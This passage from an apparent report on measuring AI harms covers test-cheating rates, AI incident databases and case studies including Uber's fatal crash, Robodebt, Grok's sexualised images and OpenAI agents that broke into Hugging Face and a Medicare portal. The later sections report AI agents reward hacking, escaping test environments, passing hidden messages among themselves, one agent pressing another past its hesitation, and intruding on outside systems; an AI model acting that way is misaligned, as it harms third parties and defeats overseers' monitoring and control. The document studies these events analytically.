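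The rates also depend on the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three sets of instructions. Stricter instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more when told not to. Under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating can therefore make a model look more capable than it is, including in tests meant to measure danger.

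Gray Swan's figures are most useful for comparing models under the same conditions. Multiplying them by the number of agents in use wouldn't predict accidents, because most office tasks may offer more or fewer chances to cheat than the 25 scenarios chosen for the test.

### Motives, defenders and whole societies

Biology trials estimate how much AI changes the chance that an attempt succeeds, but the danger also depends on who attempts it. Hong and colleagues' participants worked alone for an hourly wage and could not ask anyone for help. A terrorist group might have a trained biologist and several years to spend, or might lose interest after a month. If 10,000 people with access to a tool each independently have a one in 100,000 chance of carrying out a successful attack, the chance of at least one attack is 9.5%. If AI makes each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it rises to 13%. A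 laboratory trial cannot establish the starting chance, and if that is one in ten million instead, the same 1.4-fold increase raises the total from 0.1% to 0.14%.

Defenders can change the result too. In Zero Energy, nobody disconnected a server when an alarm went off or strengthened the network between runs. A real company might do both, or it might ignore the alarm. Publishing the test may also change the defences attackers face, since Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

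The effect on a whole society is even harder to test, because random assignment works best when giving AI to one person doesn't affect the others. In the persuasion experiments, the comparison group could carry on as before. But in an election, both sides might use AI and largely cancel each other out, or voters might stop believing any message from a stranger. Testing this would require comparing many whole towns or countries, some with AI and some without, but people almost everywhere already have access to it.

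## Counts of AI incidents and detected misuse

The best-known count of harms involving AI outside the laboratory comes from the AI Incident Database, a public archive. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's AI institute, reports that the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives 149 for 2023, so the yearly figure more than doubled in two years. The paper takes such increases as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can vouch for its safety. That may be true, but the figure could also have risen because more people use AI, or because the database's editors had time to search old news reports.

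### How an event gets into the record

Members of the public and specialists submit news stories, court papers and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide which ones describe an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The editors record what the documents allege without ruling on who is right. They leave out an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

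An event counts as a near harm only if someone or something outside the AI system intervenes to prevent the harm. A robot thrashing about qualifies if a worker cuts its power, but usually doesn't if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. Editors also normally exclude service outages, wrong answers that nobody relied on, and failures confined to a company's own testing.

The database groups all reports about one event under one incident number. It held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Grouping reports keeps a widely covered event from being counted many times, but it also gives very different events equal weight. For example, the editors created one entry when Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images, and another when a name-reading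 system reportedly skipped graduates at an Arizona college ceremony.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a largely automatic monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused actual harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another model looks for duplicates. The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become separate events.

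The "hazard" category is very broad. In May 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included among its hazards a Japanese railway's planned trial of self-driving buses and possible talks between the United States and China about AI risks. Some of its incidents are odd too. One was Ukraine's use of AI turrets against enemy drones, where the harm was intended. Another was the general ability of recent models to find and exploit software flaws, although according to the explanation published with the label, the article described no specific case of harm.

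The third project, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity, according to *How is AI harming us?* by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The tracker can reveal patterns in the database, but it collects no events of its own, so it lacks any incidents the database missed.

### What the totals show

The OECD's monitor listed about 14,783 incidents and hazards in early May 2026 and about 19,565 in early December, an increase of roughly 23 a day, or 700 a month. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports a monthly count of 435 at the start of the year and an average above 300 over the preceding months, so the pace seems to have risen sharply. However, some of the additions may be old events, because the OECD has also been reclassifying events from before November 2024 with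 its newer method.

The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which suggests that part of the increase in reported incidents comes from newspapers writing more about AI in general. But the share would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' profits, even if AI became no safer. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, tracks how shares of coverage shift among 14 themes. A theme's share can likewise fall while the number of people harmed rises.

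The AI Incident Database grows more slowly. In September 2026 the highest incident number on its front page was 1,697. That month the editors added a case that the local press had reported in 2022, in which a Kansas police lieutenant used licence-plate cameras to monitor his estranged wife. Additions like this keep changing the totals for past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) points out.

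*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that the database added from May to July 2026, at least 47 of which have incident dates before 2026. The largest groups were scams and impersonation (27), political influence operations (25), errors in legal and other formal records (19), and robots and vehicles (18). Atherton warns against reading these counts as frequencies. For example, 14 of the 25 political entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. After reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases that foreign media had ignored. A similar search in Bolivia or Ghana might have produced a cluster there instead.

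Incident databases overrepresent companies and countries that journalists write about in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors, notes this bias toward large, English-speaking AI firms. OpenAI had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's owner. Both firms have very large numbers of users and receive heavy press coverage, so their high incident counts are weak evidence that their products are more dangerous.

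These records are particularly poor at capturing social disruption. Only five of the 148 new entries concern jobs, prices or the profiling of workers and applicants. An incident has to be something that happened to someone at a certain time, and a profession that gradually stops training juniors may never produce one. The database could therefore miss AI eroding an entire occupation, even while it records individual robot crashes.

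### More incidents, perhaps at a lower rate

The number of recorded AI incidents is the product of how much people use AI, how often that use does harm, and what share of the harm gets reported. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates these three factors.

Recorded incidents rose by 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, but these totals don't show whether the rate of harm per use rose or fell. If AI use doubled over that year and journalists caught the same share of incidents, the rate fell by 22%, even though total harm rose by 55%. If use doubled but journalists caught only half as large a share as before, because a chatbot's mistake was no longer news, the rate rose by 55% and total harm roughly tripled.

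*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, tries to compare the growth of incidents with the growth of use. It combines the AI Incident Database with disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic and official data on illegal online content, and reports a decline in the "usage-to-incidents ratio". The paper's reasoning makes sense only if this ratio is incidents divided by use, in which case the decline means that incidents have grown more slowly than use. The paper argues that the true decline is steeper because some of its sources overcount incidents, but this follows only if the overcounting has grown over time, since overcounting by a constant proportion wouldn't change the percentage decline. The paper also suggests that the AI Incident Database may miss a growing share of incidents, which would make the rate appear to fall even if it hadn't.

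A falling rate therefore seems plausible, but these data don't establish it. Even if the rate is falling, the total harm from AI could be growing. Someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot needs to know the rate, while a police fraud unit has to deal with the total.

Mengesha and colleagues tested their approach by estimating in how many conversations between Americans and AI systems about suicide or self-harm the AI encouraged it or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database contained two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide. For 2025 it contained twelve, from which a language model estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Six of the twelve were about individual people, three were safety tests, and three combined many people's experiences, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Almost all of the apparent increase came from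 a change in the kind of document that reached the database, so it doesn't show that chatbots became thousands of times more dangerous in a year.

Researchers can correct for some of this. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes estimating how many recent events have yet to be reported, and using Google search data to allow for surges of public attention. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the highest plausible figure is more than 100 times the lowest. Better reporting would help more, but the law requires little reporting. As of May 2026, only the European Union and California required reports of AI incidents, and neither guaranteed that the public would see them. Daniel Atherton, the database's editor, told TIME that all the reporting worldwide covers a fraction of the harm people experience.

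### Accidents and intentional harm

The share of AI incidents coded as intentional has risen greatly. In an early coding of 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, 72 were accidents, four were deliberate or expected, and 24 were unclear. A later coding of 988 incidents used the AI Risk Repository's categories and found 560 unintentional and 416 intentional. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now puts the intentional share of the whole database at about half.

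Most of the change comes from people using AI to deceive others. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributed 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57% of those in 2025. Of the 426 malicious cases, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Systems that generate video, voices or images now feature in around half of reported incidents. Over the same years, the share of incidents that the tracker attributes to incapable or unreliable AI has fallen.

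Accidents can make up a smaller share of incidents even as their number grows. If failures rise from 30 to 40 while scams rise from 10 to 60, the share of failures drops from 75% to 40%. Deliberate deception is also easier to report than many kinds of failure. A president shown in a fake video will complain about it, while applicants rejected by a faulty hiring program may never find out that a program was involved.

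The language model that codes intent works only from the submitted reports. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of this step on ten incidents. Two human experts agreed only modestly on how severe the harms were, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions of cause, including intent, every model matched the experts' agreed answers at least as well as the experts had matched each other. With revised instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human standard on all five kinds of classification, but the researchers had used the same ten incidents to write the revisions.

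Even a large and successful test would show only that a model reads a news story as an expert would. A news story may leave out evidence like the pharmacist's email, so we cannot tell from these figures how many of the "unintentional" harms followed an ignored warning.

### What developers detect on their own services

AI companies can examine what users asked their models to do, which gives them evidence that journalists lack. They also have some choice over which cases to publish. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page summarises Anthropic's best-known disclosure, from November 2025. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-linked group had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to automate 80% to 90% of the work of breaking into about 30 targets. Anthropic then detected and blocked the campaign.

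Other cases in Atherton's list involve ordinary criminals and propagandists. Google alleged that an operation called Outsider Enterprise used Google's Gemini model to create fake websites for text-message scams. Accounts linked to China reportedly used ChatGPT in covert campaigns about American AI policy. Espionage, phishing and propaganda existed long before language models, and in these cases AI mostly did work that people would otherwise have done. That can still matter a lot, because a group that needs fewer skilled staff can attack more targets.

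Disclosures of this kind measure enforcement as well as misuse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that a company that invests more in detection will find more abuse, and that the company's figures include harm it prevented. If a company doubles its team of investigators and closes twice as many accounts, the amount of misuse may not have changed. One criminal can also open ten accounts, and a careful one may never be caught. The figures leave out people who download a model and run it privately, because they have no account for the company to close.

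In *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), Marchal, Xu and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined about 200 cases of misuse reported by the media between January 2023 and March 2024. Most of the cases required little technical skill and no advanced AI capability, and many involved impersonating somebody.

Later records of fraud look much the same. In early 2026, scammers reportedly sent two Florida families AI-generated images of their missing dogs to get money for invented vet bills. Scammers could have done this with AI models from years earlier. Much of the recorded malicious use is of this kind, which supports the claim that the spread of existing AI can do harm without further advances.

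*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) tracks publicly reported hacking attacks in which someone has stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. For each attack, it records whether the AI only assisted a human or carried out some of the attack itself.

| Year | Published attacks | AI carried out some of the attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

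This fits the improvement in hacking ability that the AI Security Institute measured in its simulated networks. The 2024 finding that misuse needs no advanced capability is therefore becoming less true of hacking. But the share may partly reflect what security firms choose to publish, because an attack that an AI conducts by itself is more newsworthy than one in which a criminal asked a chatbot to translate an email. The site rates the evidence of AI use as confirmed in 146 of its 289 cases, and only 57 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers.

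### Fraud losses and invented citations

Official fraud statistics cover far more cases than the AI databases, but they usually don't show what AI contributed. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. If AI played a part in only 1% of those complaints, there were about 8,600 such cases in one country in a year. The AI Incident Database added 27 entries on scams worldwide in three months.

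The entries also differ widely in the size of the losses. In one, a man in the Indian city of Indore reportedly lost about $2,000 to an AI-generated voice that imitated a relative. In another, scam networks using a software platform took in $75 million. Each counts as one incident. Even a complete record of losses would not show how much of the money thieves would have stolen without AI, since people were impersonating relatives in trouble long before software could copy a voice.

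Court filings give a better view of careless professional use. Language models sometimes invent legal cases or quotations, and some lawyers submit them without checking. At least nine of the 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database concern invented or faulty legal citations. One involves Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, which reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated errors. In another, an Indian company-law tribunal itself reportedly relied on precedents that didn't exist. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin, who keeps a list of court cases involving material invented by AI, had already recorded several hundred by late 2025, so the general database includes only a small share of such cases.

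These errors are unusually easy to detect because opposing lawyers want to find mistakes, judges can look up every citation, and the rulings are often public. The consulting firm KPMG allegedly published a report with invented citations too, but it had no opposing side to check it. A count of court cases is probably closer to the true number of errors than a count of faulty business reports would be, though it still misses errors in filings that nobody checked. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI.

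The list records early and recent court filings that cite invented cases as the same kind of error, though the recent ones may be more blameworthy. A lawyer who trusted a chatbot when the tools were new might not have known that it could invent a case. After several years of published sanctions, far more lawyers know about the risk, and some still file without checking.

### Tens of thousands of agent incidents

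A much larger count appeared in September 2026, when *Scoop*, an Axios article (Mills, 2026), reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included bypassing safeguards, escaping from test environments and hijacking websites. Axios's unnamed sources thought the total could grow much larger.

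The number includes successful and failed attempts, in both testing and real use. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Axios doesn't break the number down by these categories or by company. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies, and Axios gives no figure for those that did.

Mills points out that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a small percentage of bad behaviour produces a very large count. If a company ran 500,000 tests and its models misbehaved in 4% of them, it would have 20,000 incidents. If it doubled its testing, it would find about twice as many even if its models hadn't changed, and would look worse in a headline than a competitor that tested less. The choice of test can also make a large difference. Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from its test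 environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, but the company had designed the task so that escaping was the only way to solve it.

Most of these episodes would not enter the AI Incident Database, whose editors normally exclude failures that stay inside testing but include tests that harm outsiders. One entry from July 2026, for example, concerns a security evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly broke into a real company's systems. Because the Axios total and the database's total cover almost entirely different events, dividing one by the other would not show what share of incidents goes unreported.

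The larger number is still a cause for concern, despite the difference between testing and real use. OpenAI's agents had already leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website, two of several cases the company has disclosed. The failed escapes partly address Maas's worry that AI systems might not have recognisable near misses, since the companies evidently recorded enough of their models' behaviour to identify thousands of them.

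In a separate count, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, recorded 306 loss-of-control incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). Use of AI agents is unlikely to have doubled in a month, so growing use alone probably can't explain the increase. The agents may have behaved worse, or people may have become more alert to bad behaviour and more willing to report it. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know how many tasks the agents performed each month and how closely people were watching them.

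## Investigations of single AI and automation failures

Investigators can spend more than a year on a death that an incident database may cover in one paragraph. They read emails and interview staff, and often learn what the people involved knew beforehand, which separates a blameless accident from negligence or recklessness. But their cases are a poor guide to how often harm occurs, because investigators choose events that went badly and seldom study similar decisions that hurt nobody.

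The systems involved in five well-documented cases range from a program that did little more than divide by 26 to AI agents that broke into another company's servers. In each case, several people or organisations share the fault.

### Uber's self-driving test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, investigated the crash for twenty months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before impact from the car's data.

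| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It returned to "unknown", placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
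| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, then held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The human operator turned the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. It had detected her in plenty of time, but the software predicted an object's path partly from its past movement and discarded that history whenever it changed the object's classification. It therefore repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no history. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people do this. It trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

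Two automatic brakes might still have helped. Uber had programmed its own system to wait a second before braking hard, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake suddenly. The system also would not brake hard to soften a crash that its maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent. The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its brake avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

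Zwetsloot and Dafoe blame competitive pressure for the disabled brake, but Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB technical reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car had no way to choose between conflicting braking commands. Uber and Volvo had fixed both problems by the time testing resumed nine months after the crash.

A commercial motive is easier to see in Uber's staffing decision. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator with a tablet, which it said let it run more cars. The operator on the night of the crash, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to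 four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Long stretches without a failure make people worse at watching a machine, and Vasquez had completed the route 73 times. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, but in under a year they had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, dismissing nine and retraining the others. The self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no dedicated safety manager.

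Days before the crash, according to Fortune (2018), a manager named Robbie Miller also warned executives by email that the cars were "routinely in accidents" and that one had been damaged nearly every other day in February. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) adds that Miller asked for a second person back in each car, which might have saved Herzberg. The NTSB counted only 37 earlier crashes and incidents in about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's. Its count covers only cars driving themselves, so Miller may have included scrapes that happened under human control. Even so, his email is the kind of dated evidence that would matter in the hospital example.

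The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the state had collected no safety information from self-driving companies. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green objects that the NTSB described a loss of vigilance as inevitable after so many uneventful trips, but still named Vasquez's lapse as the main cause. This is a strong objection to the ranking of the causes, though not to the facts. The NTSB says it doesn't assign blame, but readers can easily take "probable cause" to mean blame.

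The courts also concentrated on Vasquez. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). Endangerment is the lesser charge, but Arizona law requires recklessness for it, which is a higher level of fault than negligence. Recklessness also fits the facts better, because someone who watches television while supervising an experimental car can hardly be unaware of the risk.

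The Uber engineers whose software discarded an object's history may have made an honest mistake. The managers who removed the second operator, knew that some operators used their phones, and seldom checked the recordings were at least negligent. An executive who understood Miller's email and left the cars on the road would be closer to reckless, although they had only a few days to act.

Investigations of single failures don't show how often such failures happen. Uber's self-driving cars had driven the 11.2-mile route of the fatal crash about 50,000 times, which gives one death in roughly 560,000 miles, compared with about one per 90 million miles on American roads at the time. But this figure leaves out Uber's testing on all other routes, so it overstates the danger by an unknown amount.

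### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was an automated search for people who had received too much welfare. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and used no machine learning. Mortgage Business reports that it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. That averages about A$4,000 per person and more than 1,700 people a week.

Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The scheme divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

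Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, when she has no income. For simplicity, assume the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She correctly receives A$6,500. The program averages her wages over the whole year, which gives her an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had no work. At that income her benefit would have been only A$50 a fortnight, so the program calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight and a total debt of A$5,850, none of which she actually owes.

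Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission into the scheme, explains in The Conversation that many people on benefits do not have one. Averaging is especially likely to give the wrong answer for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

A clerk with a calculator could have made the same mistake, but automation let the government repeat it on a very large scale without anyone having to look at a payslip. If a clerk needed two hours to get the real figures from an employer, checking 1,700 people a week would have taken about 90 full-time clerks. The government instead made the people who received the letters find old payslips and disprove the debts.

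The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention this advice. The Commission also described officials going to great lengths to please ministers who wanted savings, a pressure that came from the budget rather than from commercial competition.

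Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected the use of income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme continued. Each decision settled only one person's debt, so the government could lose a case and keep sending debt letters to everyone else. A faulty car that kills someone is usually taken off the road, at least for a while, but each of these errors looked like a private dispute about money.

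In 2020 the government settled a class action and cut to zero every debt based on income averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised. The Robodebt Royal Commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2024). In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the later prime minister, Albanese, quotes the Commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

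Robodebt was an accident only in the sense that nobody needed the debts to be false. The software did what its designers had specified. Anyone who tried the formula on a seasonal worker's record would have seen the problem, so the scheme was at least negligent. Officials who knew about the legal advice or the tribunal decisions and kept the scheme going are better described as reckless, since a wish to save money can't justify demanding money that people don't owe. Not every official who worked on the scheme knew about the advice or the decisions, and a royal commission's findings are not convictions.

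The case is strong evidence that scale alone can turn a simple error into a national harm. It also shows how slowly an institution can respond when the people who notice a fault cannot stop it. Better technology might even have helped, for example by collecting fortnightly payslips automatically.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Unlike the people who received Robodebt letters, who were victims of the system, many of Grok's users were the ones doing harm. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and has an account on Musk's social network, X. Around the start of 2026, people on X used it to make sexualised images from photographs of others, including children.

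The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images made with Grok showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. These figures don't show how many people were victims, because some users may have altered pictures of themselves or of invented people.

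Before Grok, people could already fake such pictures with ordinary editing software, but doing so took time and patience. Grok removed most of that work, and because it operated through an account on X, the same service could create an image and show it to an audience. With so many members of the public using the tool, some malicious use was close to certain, and xAI would struggle to argue that it was a surprise.

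The first public explanation came from xAI's chatbot, which posted that it had "identified lapses in safeguards" and was urgently fixing them (Parkin, 2026, *Elon Musk's X under fire from Ofcom*). The post is poor evidence of what xAI's staff knew, because a chatbot can generate a plausible apology without access to its maker's internal discussions.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X and xAI in early January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Law Society of Ireland, *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe*, 2026). X then said that Grok would stop "undressing" images of real people in places where this is illegal (IT Brief UK, *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk*, 2026). Ofcom called the change a "welcome development" but continued its investigation, and the UK's Information Commissioner began a separate one (CMS, *Grok in deep trouble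 over deepfakes*).

X announced a restriction within about two weeks of the scandal, so it could probably have considered one before launch. But the announcement doesn't prove that the restriction worked, and a hurried filter might have blocked harmless pictures or missed harmful ones. X also limited the restriction to places where the images are illegal, which left people elsewhere without the same protection.

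Ofcom says its job is to judge whether a site took appropriate steps to protect people in the UK, not to judge individual users. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) explains that one issue is whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service. The answer would be strong evidence of whether X was negligent or reckless. If an assessment predicted these images and the company released the feature anyway without good reason, the release was reckless. If nobody made an assessment, the company may have been negligent, unless other evidence shows that its managers already knew about the danger.

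In a later update, Ofcom was still requesting information, and it must issue a provisional decision before a final one. These statements describe the allegations and the procedure but make no finding of fault. The company's incentives are also harder to document than Uber's or the Australian government's. A permissive image tool may attract users and attention, but showing that this influenced the company's decision would require internal messages or release records.

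Users who knowingly made sexualised pictures of people without their consent acted maliciously. Negligence is the more cautious description of xAI's and X's conduct, but recklessness is quite plausible. Many classifications would put the whole episode under "misuse", which obscures the release decision.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be isolated from the internet broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking a test of hacking ability and were meant to attack software inside it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were looking for answers to the test.

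The behaviour had begun during training in May. Agents that were meant to work separately found ways to leave messages for one another, and some gained access to the internet. One team at OpenAI saw signs of both in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail, and the company opened a security investigation the next day. Staff repaired the service and resumed the hacking tests, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. By 8 July the agents had created another message board.

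The intrusion into Hugging Face took place over the following days. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff linked it to the intrusion the next day, and the company disclosed the link publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI identifies several causes. Training had rewarded some agents for reward hacking, the kind of cheating that Vaid studied in experiments, and they did it more as one training run went on. The test also included many tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents also rarely gave up, though an agent that gave up early would have done no damage.

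Most agents already had the answer they needed, but they had read online that the test would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the days they spent cheating through intrusion did not raise their scores.

The agents also influenced one another. One agent noted in its written reasoning that its task did not cover attacks on a real outside company, and it paused. Another agent then posted an instruction to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. A monitor that read the first agent's reasoning at the time might have caught the problem earlier, which matters for judging OpenAI. OpenAI has since put much more computing power into this kind of monitoring.

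On one reading, this was an unforeseen accident. No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they combined several new methods that the company had not anticipated. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the incident "possibly the first of its kind" and praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

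The other reading is that OpenAI took a known risk. Researchers had known about reward hacking for a decade. The company was deliberately testing how well its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public models have. Its staff had seen unauthorised messages and internet access about six weeks before the intrusion, and a service had already failed. Perrow's theory of normal accidents fits the complex interactions between agents but not the timing, because OpenAI had weeks to step in.

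The known facts best fit negligence by the organisation. Recklessness would require that someone understood the May warnings and still allowed the tests to continue. According to OpenAI, the people who restarted the tests had not seen the warnings. That may clear the individuals of recklessness, but a company that tests hacking agents has a clear duty to get such warnings to the people in charge.

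Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the incident is portrayed, though its account includes embarrassing facts such as the May sightings. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its understanding, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's account. The details took time to emerge. In late July OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also accessed four other services (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*). Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report that month with OpenAI's seven-bullet update. OpenAI's full report followed on 26 August.

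### The Medicare portal

By then, OpenAI's security team had recorded another breach. On 19 June an internal agent with fewer safeguards than public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline, based on emails and messages released to parliament.

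| Period in 2026 | State of knowledge | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI's security team documented the breach by the end of this period | 54 |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew, but had not told the agency that runs Medicare | 29 |
| 10 to 19 September | The agency had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office had not heard | 9 |
| 19 to 24 September | The prime minister's office knew, but the public did not | 5 |

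The direct harm seems to have been small. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) says the portal held aggregate data on health spending. It dates the breach to 18 July, which conflicts with the released documents. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody believed at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that the incident may also have compromised three other government systems.

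Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said that the company had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (quoted in Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The first 54 days are easier to excuse than the next 29, because OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs and may not have known about it for most of the first period. Checking the finding would explain some of the later delay, but the company then sent its warning to an inbox for public tips, where nobody noticed it until the following afternoon. Australian officials took another week to tell the prime minister's office.

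OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion within about a day of discovering it, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. The Australian agency had noticed nothing, and OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell it. Two cases can't prove that OpenAI disclosed sooner because the victim already knew, but they show why a regulator might want a fixed deadline for reporting breaches that the victim has not detected.

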